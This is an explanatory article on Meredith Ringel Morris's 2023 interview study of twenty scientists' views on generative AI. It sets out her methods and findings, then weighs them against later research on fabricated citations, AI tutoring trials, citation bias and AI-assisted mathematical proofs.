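# Meredith Ringel Morris's 2023 interview study of scientists' views on generative AI

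## How the twenty interviews were done and what they can show

In January and February 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, then at Google Research, interviewed twenty scientists from outside computer science about how generative AI might affect their fields. Generative AI models produce new text, images, code or other content from a prompt, usually a request in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the best known of them, had been public for about two months. Morris reported in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023) that in nearly all cases the scientists pictured a tool that would complement or speed up their work, not automate science. None of them thought AI likely to replace senior experts like themselves any time soon, if ever. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that August, Morris singled out the same result as notable.

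Morris works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. She founded the Ability research group at Microsoft before joining Google, according to her Google Research staff profile. She later became a director at Google DeepMind and first author of "Levels of AGI" (2023), a scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers called the scheme a first step in measuring that progress.

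Morris thanks Google's Curie team for suggesting and supporting the study. It therefore began inside a company that builds generative AI, and Morris hoped its findings would guide the design of AI tools for scientists. How strongly the interviews support the main result depends on whom she asked and how, and on which AI systems those people had seen by then.

### The systems of early 2023

A language model is a generative model for text and code. It learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it composes an answer by adding one likely piece after another. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether the answer is true, so the model can produce a hallucination, a false or invented output presented as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

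OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series and warned in the announcement that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. It had no source of truth to use when training the model with rewards. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate human trainers' answers misled it, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, not what the trainer knows. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023), published on 24 January, about when the interviews began, put the problem more simply: ChatGPT had no yardstick for assessing accuracy.

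Some of the interviewees had also tried Galactica, a language model that Meta built specifically for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes, along with chemical formulas and protein sequences. They hoped it would replace search engines as the way to access scientific literature. The way they handled references helps explain what went wrong. They put special markers around every citation in the training text, so the model learned to predict which paper a passage should cite. It produced the reference from its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, without looking it up in a catalogue. Taylor and colleagues warned that models that store information this way may blend pieces of it together.

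Meta withdrew Galactica's public demonstration on 17 November 2022, after three days, following an outcry over false and sometimes offensive output, including invented citations. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that people had treated a research project as a product and expected it to write their papers. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the withdrawal. It also produced false output, and it reached a far larger public.

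The interviews also predate GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023) reported that OpenAI put the new model in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, where ChatGPT had scored in the 10th. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the model was also 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual responses in the company's internal tests. The twenty scientists therefore spoke to Morris during the roughly three and a half months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. When she wrote up the study, she noted that GPT-4 had already changed the situation and that some of the scientists' suggestions might be out of date.

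### Whom Morris asked, and what

Seven of the twenty scientists were women and thirteen were men. All had a PhD in a field relevant to their discipline and worked in the United States. Morris left out anyone with a doctorate in computer science because the people who develop generative AI already know how that field works, and she wanted other perspectives.

Every interviewee had a tie to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Morris attributes this restriction to confidentiality. Nine were full-time employees. The other eleven worked mainly at universities or research institutes but also worked for Alphabet, for instance as consultants one day a week or during a sabbatical. Morris found them by snowball sampling, in which a researcher reaches participants through other participants and contacts, and by asking Alphabet's University Relations department for a list of visiting faculty. The interviewees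 were unpaid. Morris says they volunteered because they were interested in helping Alphabet innovate responsibly in AI for the scientific professions, which is a reason to expect them to be sympathetic.

The twenty interviewees' disciplines lean towards the physical and earth sciences. Two study earthquakes and two work on quantum computing. The social scientists are two sociologists, a medical anthropologist and a behavioural economist, with no psychologist or political scientist.

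Each interview took place by video call and lasted between thirty and forty-five minutes. The format was semi-structured, meaning that Morris worked from a fixed list of questions but could follow up whatever came up. Her script had four blocks:

1. Background: consent, demographic details, field of study and affiliations.
2. The discipline: a scientific problem the person was working on, the biggest challenges in the field, the obstacles facing junior scholars, and the chores that scientists wished somebody could automate.
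3. Generative AI: how well the person knew systems such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E 2, and then how such tools, present or future, might affect teaching, learning about related work, forming and testing hypotheses, designing experiments and handling data, and communicating results.
4. Concerns: what it would take to trust a generative AI tool in science, what worried the person about its use, and anything else they wished to add.

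The wording of the questions matters for the main result. Morris asked what generative AI *tools* might affect, and the scientists answered by describing a tool. She had just asked them which chores they would like to hand over, which introduced the idea of assistance before AI came up. The script has no direct question about whether AI might one day do a scientist's whole job. The scientists may well have held the view that Morris reports, and several defended it with arguments of their own, but the questions made it easy to express.

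Morris took notes during the calls and recorded them to fill any gaps, using AI software to produce transcripts where she needed them. Four sessions went unrecorded by mistake, so she had only her notes for those. Using a form of thematic analysis, she read the notes and transcripts repeatedly, labelled what people had said and developed a set of themes from the labels. She then sorted the individual responses under the themes, merging or refining some of them, a step that designers call affinity diagramming. The analysis produced six areas of scientific work (education, data, literature reviews, coding, discovery and communication) and a seventh theme, trust, that ran through all of them.

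Most of these themes match questions in the interview script, so it is not surprising that they came up. The exception is coding, which none of the questions cover, so the scientists probably talked about it with less prompting from the interviewer.

### What twenty people can reveal

Suppose Morris had drawn her twenty interviewees at random from all scientists. If a share *p* of scientists hold some view, the chance that a given interviewee does not hold it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the twenty does is (1 − *p*)^20. The chance of hearing the view at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. For a view that 10% of scientists hold, that is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

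| Share of scientists who hold the view | Chance that at least one of 20 voices it | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 20% | 99% | 93% |

Twenty random interviews would therefore catch most common opinions and miss many rare ones. By the same formula, a view absent from all twenty interviews could still belong to as many as 14% of scientists at the 95% confidence level, since (1 − 0.14)^20 is about 0.05. Estimates of how common a view is would be even less precise. If ten of the twenty agreed with something, the share among all scientists could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

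Researchers do use calculations like this to plan interview studies. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offered a tool for choosing a sample size after finding that existing guidelines ranged from around 2 participants to over 400. By their method, a study needs 29 participants, nine more than Morris had, for an 80% chance of encountering a theme at least twice when one person in ten holds it. Other qualitative researchers rejected the approach. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, said its quantitative logic was at odds with exploratory research and feared that funders and reviewers would turn it into a rule. Emmel, a sociologist at Leeds, objected that the tool treats finding themes as the end of the analysis, when many researchers see it as a step towards an interpretation.

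Morris's sample was not random, so her interviews can't be used to estimate what percentage of scientists hold a given opinion. She recruited people through contacts and a company's own lists, and people recruited in these ways tend to resemble one another. For example, all twenty already had some familiarity with generative AI, which surprised Morris and which she attributed to their exposure to the technology industry.

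The calculation also assumes that everyone who holds a view will voice it. The scientists had at most forty-five minutes for all four blocks and could skip questions, so one who never mentioned fake data may still have worried about it a good deal. If only half of those who hold a view would bring it up unprompted, the 14% limit doubles to about 28%, even with a random sample. Morris sensibly gives few counts. She mostly writes "several", "many" or "most", and it would be a mistake to use those words to estimate what fraction of the twenty, or of scientists in general, held a view.

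### Limits and strengths of the design

Morris acknowledges that the study leaves out many disciplines and that scientists in other countries might think differently. Because of their ties to Alphabet, the interviewees probably knew more about generative AI than their peers and may have been more favourable to new technology. They also had to speculate about systems that did not exist. Morris suspects that they mostly imagined faster and more accurate versions of existing tools, an assumption she thinks is probably wrong. Some of what they asked for, such as finding patterns in large datasets, does not need generative AI, since other kinds of machine learning can do it.

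Morris also worked alone, a limitation missing from her list. She asked the questions, decided what counted as a theme and sorted the answers into themes, and no second person coded the same material to see whether they would find the same themes. This is common practice in interview research, and Morris had more than twenty years of experience with such methods. But readers cannot separate what the scientists stressed from what she found striking, especially where she summarises instead of quoting.

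These biases do not all work in the same direction. A group that leans towards technology should, if anything, overstate what AI will do, which makes its doubts somewhat more credible, such as the complaints from Alphabet employees that language models invent references. The main result is harder to interpret. Enthusiasm would have led the scientists to expect more automation, but the crude tools of the day and the natural reluctance of senior experts to think themselves replaceable would have led them to expect less. The interviews do not show how much each of these mattered.

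The interviews are good at bringing out scientists' reasons. A geophysicist told Morris that he would accept a model nobody could understand so long as its predictions were accurate, while an economist thought he might want the AI to explain its answers, especially when it suggested something that people found unlikely. A yes-or-no question about whether AI should be explainable would have missed these conditions. Interviews are also good at showing the range of opinion, since one person is enough to prove that a view exists. One hydrologist could easily see AI coming up with research questions within fifty years, though most of the others disagreed. Estimating how many scientists share his view would require a larger and more representative sample.

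## What the scientists said about literature, data, code and discovery

Much of the work that the twenty scientists wanted to hand over to AI was preparation for research, such as reading published work, getting data into usable form and making software run. They also wanted help choosing between experiments. Most did not want to hand over the task of coming up with new research ideas, which they expected people to keep doing.

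### Keeping up with the literature

An immunologist told Morris that starting a new project meant reading "paper after paper after paper". A bioinformatician said that a search for p53, a protein involved in about half of all cancers, could return tens of millions of articles. A hydrologist thought the scientific literature had become too large to be useful.

The immunologist wanted to search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and have an AI write a two-page digest of the top 200 results. He also wanted it to write review articles on demand, summarising the research on a topic, because some topics have none. A materials scientist said a review can be out of date by the time it appears. AI-written reviews fit sociology less well. A sociologist said everyone in his field reads the annual reviews in which a famous senior researcher surveys a subject, and Morris wondered whether a faster,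 more specialised AI version could make up for losing that person's perspective.

Several interviewees hoped that AI would find links between disciplines. The immunologist pointed to computational biology, which had gained much from concepts in physics. A seismologist said that researchers currently find out whether one field's methods suit another through a "random walk process". A second sociologist, who studies science and technology, noted that different fields may use different names for the same concept, which makes it hard to know what to search for. The hydrologist wanted AI to reach across "silos", groups of researchers who mostly cite one another, sometimes because they work in the same part of the world.

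The tools they had tried fell far short of this. A geophysicist asked Galactica basic questions about earth science, and its answers included claims that earthquakes are the most powerful force in the solar system and that Mount Everest is made of igneous rock. A geographer's colleague asked ChatGPT for references and got a neat list of nonexistent papers attributed to real scientists and real journals. A speech scientist complained that ChatGPT gave no links to its sources and that tracking down every reference by hand would use up whatever time the tool saved.

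Accurate summaries can mislead too. The sociologist of science spoke of the "politics of summarization", meaning that what a model includes or omits affects how readers understand a subject, and many of them will never open the original papers. The immunologist's two-page digest of 200 papers, for example, would have about 1,000 words, or five per paper, so it would have to leave out nearly everything.

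### Invented references since 2023

Newer models still invent references, though less often than the systems the scientists complained about. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Overall, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

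The test was demanding, since 50 of the passages had originally carried a fabricated reference and so had no correct one to find. But any real paper with a working identifier counted as verifiable, whether or not it supported the passage. The errors have also become subtler. Even when the models named a real paper and identified it correctly, they got the authors right only about half the time. When they got them wrong, they usually kept the true first author and invented the rest. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined to answer just over half the time, but 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

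A physicist had told Morris that suggested citations should link directly to the source. Models with web search now provide such links, but some of the links are invented too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool for checking addresses, broken links fell to under 1%. The fix is simple and effective, but a working link shows only that a page exists, and a scientist still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

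Many authors evidently don't check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references never match any database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how common unmatched references were before ChatGPT and treated the later excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in a collection of biology preprints to 1.91% in one of social science papers. The researchers projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied.

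Counts of papers, rather than references, show a similar pattern. In an audit reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz's group found that one biomedical paper in 277 cited a nonexistent work in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Papers by experts in language models also contain such references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies these models. Most of the papers dated from 2025.

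The audit by Zhao and colleagues also bears on the hydrologist's silos, which some interviewees feared AI would reinforce by repeatedly steering readers to the same work. When an invented reference carried a real scientist's name, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the scientists named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. This supports the fear more than the hope, but the evidence comes from papers whose authors had missed at least one false reference. A tool designed to search outside a scientist's usual circle might do better.

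### Getting data into shape

Preparing data was the difficulty the scientists mentioned most often. A fluid dynamicist, a professor of engineering and geological sciences, called it "the central bottleneck" in research. Most data in his field are public, he said, but not ready to use. A student combining satellite weather observations from several government agencies has to find each source, get access to it, convert the files to a common format and remove wrong or duplicate entries. In some fields people must then label the data by hand. All this can take a graduate student months or even years before analysis begins.

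Some of the data are scattered through published papers. A biochemist described reading more than 100 of them and copying one measurement from each into a spreadsheet before she could design her own experiment. A materials scientist liked the idea of having a language model do this but wondered whether it would introduce errors. Her worry seems well founded, since models sometimes make up references. Wrong numbers in a spreadsheet would also be harder to spot than made-up titles, which a reader can look up if they seem suspicious.

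The geographer went further and suggested generating data that nobody can collect, such as satellite images of places hidden by cloud or closed to observation for political reasons. Such an image would be a model's estimate, which could be useful for developing software but can't replace an observation. The geophysicist feared that people would use the same ability to fabricate genetic or protein data, either to attract money for biotechnology start-ups or to improve their academic reputations. He thought the life sciences were more vulnerable than astronomy or earth science because life scientists often keep their data private, so nobody else can inspect it.

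Other fields have too little data. The speech scientist works with people who have rare communication problems, such as those caused by the nerve disease ALS, and doubted that models that learn from enormous datasets would suit his work. The geophysicist had the same doubt about using them to study large earthquakes.

### Interviews and other qualitative data

Two of the social scientists considered using AI to analyse interviews and similar material. A medical anthropologist thought that a more standardised method might persuade government agencies to take such evidence seriously. She had recently seen the US Food and Drug Administration struggle with it. But she said that full automation would remove the human reflection that anthropologists consider fundamental. The sociologist who spoke about annual reviews was open to the method if researchers could explain what the AI had done, because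 otherwise they couldn't publish.

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, put similar questions to twenty qualitative researchers between June and August 2024. Sixteen were PhD students, and the study did not select people for their interest in AI. Fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analysing data. They had more success drafting interview questions and recruitment letters than with analysis. Those who asked ChatGPT to label their material or find themes in it often found the results too general.

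One sociologist in that study had made the technique work by leaving the interpretation to people. The researcher drew up 16 or 18 categories by hand, had a model sort through millions of Reddit comments for rare cases of gender-based harassment, and then went through the results manually. Others feared, as the anthropologist had, that they would lose their understanding of the material if they skipped the slow work of reading and labelling it. One asked how she or anyone would know what the model had missed.

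Schroeder and colleagues also heard a lot about privacy, which Morris does not mention in her account of qualitative analysis. Researchers who study undocumented immigrants or political exiles thought it wrong to put those people's words into the commercial models then available. Another researcher pointed out that companies keep updating their models, so the same request may give a different answer later. That makes it harder to meet the sociologist's condition of explaining exactly how an analysis was done.

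### Writing and maintaining code

Many scientists outside computer science depend on programming, but few have formal training in it. The bioinformatician said that every laboratory in her field builds its own software, and that setting up a computer to run even established packages can take months. When the student who wrote the code leaves, the laboratory often loses the knowledge of how it works, and many laboratories have to start again every few years. A climate scientist described models with millions of lines of FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s that modern computer science courses seldom teach. Poor design made these models hard for other scientists to use. Three interviewees added that students without coding experience find it difficult to enter climate science.

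ChatGPT was already of some use for writing algorithms and code. A physicist who designs quantum algorithms asked it to compose one and found the result better than he had expected, though not particularly good. The speech scientist said it "made up code that looked good but didn't work", but he still found it quicker than looking up how to use a function. He estimated that an accurate tool would make him at least 30 to 40% faster at coding.

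The gain to his research as a whole would be smaller. If he coded 40% faster, he would finish the same work in 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the time. If he spent half his week coding, he would save about 14% of the week, minus any time spent checking.

The main worry was how to check the AI's work. A crash at least shows that something is wrong with the code, but a subtle bug can produce a plausible false result, which a scientist with little training in programming would struggle to notice. The immunologist described the same problem in statistics. Many biologists find it hard to calculate how large an experiment needs to be, and AI could help them, but they would also find it hard to tell when its answer was wrong. The fluid dynamicist was concerned that if a model reproduced somebody's code from its training data, the owner might have a legal claim to credit for discoveries made with that code.

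### Choosing experiments and simulating people

Experiments take time and money, so the scientists wanted advice on which ones to run. The hydrologist said that his colleagues often take measurements where the ground is easy to reach instead of where they would learn the most. The geophysicist wanted help placing earthquake sensors, and the materials scientist hoped to cut down on trial and error in the laboratory. The immunologist found it hard to design an experiment whose result would fit only one explanation, and the best design might be too slow or expensive to carry out.

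A behavioural economist proposed replacing some human participants with language models. He had read a paper in which another economist did this with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Human players often refuse offers they consider unfair. Simulated participants would be cheap, and researchers could use them to check whether earlier findings in social science hold up.

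Morris noted that nobody had yet shown how closely such simulated answers match those of real people. The ultimatum game is also an easy case for a language model, because its training data probably include many descriptions of the game and its usual results, which the model could repeat without predicting anything about people. For the same reason, agreement between a model and an old experiment would be weak evidence that the experiment was sound. A better test would use new experiments whose human results the model cannot have seen.

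The physicist who had asked for links worried that AI might exaggerate research fads if everyone took advice from similar models. After the discovery of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, so many materials researchers turned to it that they neglected other materials. Each scientist could be making a sensible choice while the field as a whole slowed down. The fluid dynamicist similarly expected large groups of scientists to choose whatever problems the available tools made easy. These are predictions about whole fields, so interviews cannot settle them.

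### Can a model trained on the past produce anything new?

The fluid dynamicist argued that a model trained only on past data could never generate a novel research idea, because research by definition goes beyond what is already there. The physicist predicted only that AI would make research more incremental. A specialist in quantum computing hardware doubted that AI could choose good research questions, because doing so takes a great deal of context that "kind of lives in people's heads" and that nobody could give to a computer.

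A quantum chemist thought future AI systems might reach the level of a "third year graduate student", but never that of more senior doctoral candidates, whose job is to create new knowledge. The hydrologist disagreed. He called finding a question the hard part of science but could imagine AI doing it one day. But like the climate scientist, he questioned whether models trained on past weather would work in a changed climate.

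The fluid dynamicist's argument has a gap, because a model trained only on past data can still produce results that those data don't contain. The axioms and rules of mathematics are old, for example, but they imply countless theorems that nobody has written down, and combining known steps in a new order can lead to one of them. In early 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that a language model would ever do this for an important problem, but two companies' models did so in October 2026.

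The problem was 3-SAT, in which the goal is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2^*n* steps. Faster methods were known, but their running times still had the form 2^(*cn*), where *c* is a constant. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that *c* could never fall below some fixed positive number. Cook (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that, under the hypothesis, the worst-case time would always be "exponential".

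Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent, divided by *n*, shrinks towards zero as the puzzle gets larger. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October after producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's model independently refuted the same hypothesis. Voss (2026) pointed out in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm, though new, has no practical use for now because it is faster than brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

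The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later was much closer than the 3-SAT result to the collaboration that Morris's interviewees imagined. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, found while working with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

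The 3-SAT result refutes the fluid dynamicist's argument as a general claim, because a model trained on past data produced an important idea that was not in those data. The result also exceeds the limit the quantum chemist set, at least in theoretical computer science, where few would expect a third-year student to overturn a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years.

The hardware specialist's argument holds up better because it concerns the choice of questions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, and generations of mathematicians had made the Riemann hypothesis famous, so the models did not have to work out that either problem was worth solving. Most of the twenty scientists also have to wait for evidence from the physical world, which the models did not. Independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof with Lean's checkers the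 day after its release, whereas the geophysicist thought that verifying a forecast of a large earthquake might take decades or even centuries.

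## What the scientists said about teaching, publishing, fairness, skills and trust

Morris's interviewees agreed that generative AI would probably change science education, and Morris thought help with writing was one of its biggest near-term uses. Many of the interviewees' worries about teaching, papers and grant applications concerned what students and other scientists would do with tools that worked well.

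### Tutoring

The speech scientist imagined a student asking a chatbot about a concept and then explaining it back to test their understanding. The quantum chemist wanted students to try a chatbot before going to a teaching assistant, including for help with troublesome simulation software. The biochemist said her field had a huge "jargon barrier". She pictured a student at a seminar looking up a protein the speaker had just mentioned, to follow the rest of the talk. The hardware specialist warned that a tutor with poor knowledge could mislead people, and beginners are the least able to notice.

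Two randomized trials have since tested AI tutoring, with opposite results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reported that lessons using Gemini raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They found that access to an AI study assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th to about the 36th percentile.

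| | Sierra Leone | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Form of the AI | Lessons that teachers built around Gemini, with pupils working in pairs | An optional GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
| Use | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | About 15% tried it at least once |
| Requests | 5% of conversations mainly sought direct answers | 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions |
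| Outcome | A maths test from an outside organisation | Final course grades |

The two figures for requests are not directly comparable, because the Maryland researchers counted explanations together with solutions. But the pupils in Sierra Leone had more guidance. Their teachers set the goals, prepared opening questions and led a discussion afterwards. Maryland's instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer instead of giving it, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

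The low use also makes it hard to believe that the Maryland result measures the effect of tutoring. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argued that so little use could not plausibly have such a large effect. A rough calculation supports him. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to the third percentile. Yet about 40% of the users had only one session.

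Something other than the assistant may have lowered the grades. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains that the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant. With so few professors, chance differences in how they taught and graded could matter a good deal. Maryland's provost said the study had no "clear findings" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has delayed a wider release. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, but much better evidence that students may ignore an AI tutor.

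The Sierra Leone result has weaknesses too. Google was testing its own product, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small.

The students' age does not explain the contrast. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Some tools coached students by asking questions, and others simulated clients or organisations for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how far each group's scores had moved from earlier years. On exams taken without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.26 when the researchers analysed whole classes. The trial was too small to show which designs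 worked best, and it covered mainly applied science and mathematics. Together with the Sierra Leone trial, it supports the interviewees' hope for AI tutoring when a teacher builds the AI into the course.

### Cheating

The interviewees widely agreed that language models made cheating easier and harder to detect, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that dishonest students would cheat anyway and that honest ones would not start. The medical anthropologist expected people to come to see AI as "like a calculator", and a sociologist said it would be "hypocritical" to forbid students a tool that scientists found useful. Others saw an opportunity to improve assessment. The fluid dynamicist, for instance, suggested oral exams.

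Some also thought the models knew too little to be much help in advanced courses. The geographer compared ChatGPT's writing to that of a "C student" at an elite university. That was a reasonable view of the systems of early 2023, but it is no reason to be reassured about current models, which can refute a major hypothesis in computer science.

Some scientists wanted new exams, but a professor of aerospace engineering said that faculty are already overworked and many don't have time to write new problems. Oral exams can take even longer. At twenty minutes per student, a class of 200 would take about 67 hours. Most of the classes in the trial by Li and colleagues used supervised exams on paper. These avoid much of the extra work because the questions don't have to be ones a chatbot can't answer, but they don't stop students from using chatbots for homework or essays.

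### Writing and reviewing papers

The scientists most often wanted a model to write a first draft that they would then edit. They thought the related-work section especially suitable because they found tracking down references tedious. The physicist who designs quantum algorithms preferred to supply rough notes and have a model turn them into clear prose, since "a lot of scientists aren't very good writers". The biochemist had already asked ChatGPT to cut a 400-word abstract to 200 words and thought it did a pretty good job.

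The scientists were even more eager to automate grant applications. The fluid dynamicist called much of the text sent to funding agencies "fairly generic". The geographer thought that AI drafts could teach junior scientists how to phrase a proposal. Some of this writing may exist mainly to satisfy a requirement, and automating that part would save time without removing much thought. But if every applicant can produce a polished proposal, funders will be less able to judge by polish who has a good idea.

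All twenty scientists said they would not trust a model to write a scholarly article on its own. Even a capable model might not have changed their minds, because they valued the critical reflection that writing requires. This objection is more durable than the lack of trust, which better models could remove. The interview script has no direct question about autonomous papers, so it is unclear how Morris established that everyone agreed.

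The aerospace engineer suggested that AI could also help with peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before a journal accepts it. A model could check whether a submission was new before it reached human reviewers, or turn a reviewer's notes into a readable report. Authors could use a similar tool to find weaknesses before submitting. The sociologist of science said peer review was already under strain before the pandemic, and that reviewers became harder to find during it.

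She also feared that AI would produce more poor papers than reviewers could handle. If AI halved the time each review took but doubled the number of submissions, reviewers would be no better off. The seismologist said that more weak papers would make it harder to choose what to read, but noted that bad science was common before AI. The biochemist worried about deliberate disinformation, such as fake papers about vaccines or climate change, which could reduce public trust in science. Some interviewees wanted authors to disclose their use of AI so that others could read the work more sceptically. Disclosure might help with honest authors, but people who fabricate papers have no reason to comply.

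### Who would gain

The fluid dynamicist said more than half the graduate students in his department spoke English as a second language, and he expected language models to reduce the inequities they face in publishing. The speech scientist thought the tools would "raise the floor" for anyone who struggles with writing. Morris suggested that AI coding tools could also open science to students who cannot program, including those from groups less likely to study programming, such as women and Black and Latino students.

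The sociologist who spoke about annual reviews hoped that literature tools would draw attention to scholars from marginalised groups, more institutions and researchers in the Global South. Summaries might also help scientists whose institutions cannot afford paywalled journals, though getting round a paywall this way raises legal and ethical questions. So far, models seem to favour papers that are free to read. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audited ten models and found that between 77% and 92% of the real works they cited were open access, compared with roughly half of the published literature.

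On trust, however, the interviewees wanted AI to prioritise trustworthy scholars, institutions and journals. The aerospace engineer wanted help finding "premier work" among the many weak papers. These wishes are understandable from people with too much to read, but a tool that favours established names will tend to hide the scholars the sociologist wanted it to reveal.

Later tests suggest that this conflict is real. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten computer science papers at a time and asked for the best match to a question. They then swapped prestige details, such as the journal or conference, citation counts and authors' publication records, between high- and low-status papers, leaving every title and abstract unchanged. The recommendation changed in about 39% of cases,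 generally towards the paper with the more prestigious details. The journal or conference had the most influence, and the authors' institutions had very little. Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. It reduced mentions of prestige in their stated reasons much more than it reduced the effect of prestige on their recommendations, so a scientist who read only the reasons would underestimate the bias.

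AI models favour some papers over others even when prestige is hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers with false author names and no citation counts, and let them cite up to ten. The tenth of papers that the models cited most received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance. Eight human experts showed no comparable pattern, although one of them completed most of the work. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, so using several would not solve the problem. The experiment supports the interviewees' fear that AI could repeatedly direct everyone to the same work, but it covered only one topic and does not show that the neglected papers came from marginalised scholars.

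Tutoring may also widen gaps, since stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained more. Google and Fab AI estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, compared with only about 0.06 for one who started equally far below.

### Lost skills and lost jobs

Several of Morris's interviewees described what researchers often call "deskilling", which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Morris does not use the word. The aerospace engineer feared that students who let AI summarise their readings and draft their essays would miss the chance to reflect on ideas and lose the motivation to combine them. The physicist who had asked for links wanted to know whether faster literature searches would make up for the insights that scientists gain by reading. Morris also warned that too much automated writing could leave future scientists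 with weaker critical thinking.

Losing some skills matters less than losing others. The physicist who designs quantum algorithms noted that students must learn complicated software commands for homework that is not meant to teach programming. Letting AI handle the commands could leave more time for the physics. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers' attitudes, makes a similar distinction when discussing doctoral training. It suggests that learning may depend on which parts of a task the researcher still controls, but its results do not show whether worries about skills explain the researchers' attitudes.

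Job loss is a separate concern from loss of skill. The behavioural economist predicted that "AI will hollow out a middle level of workers" across society. Morris thought science might also have less need for programmers, laboratory and teaching assistants, and some kinds of graduate student. The economist was less worried about the long run, saying that people do not regret the jobs lost a hundred years ago.

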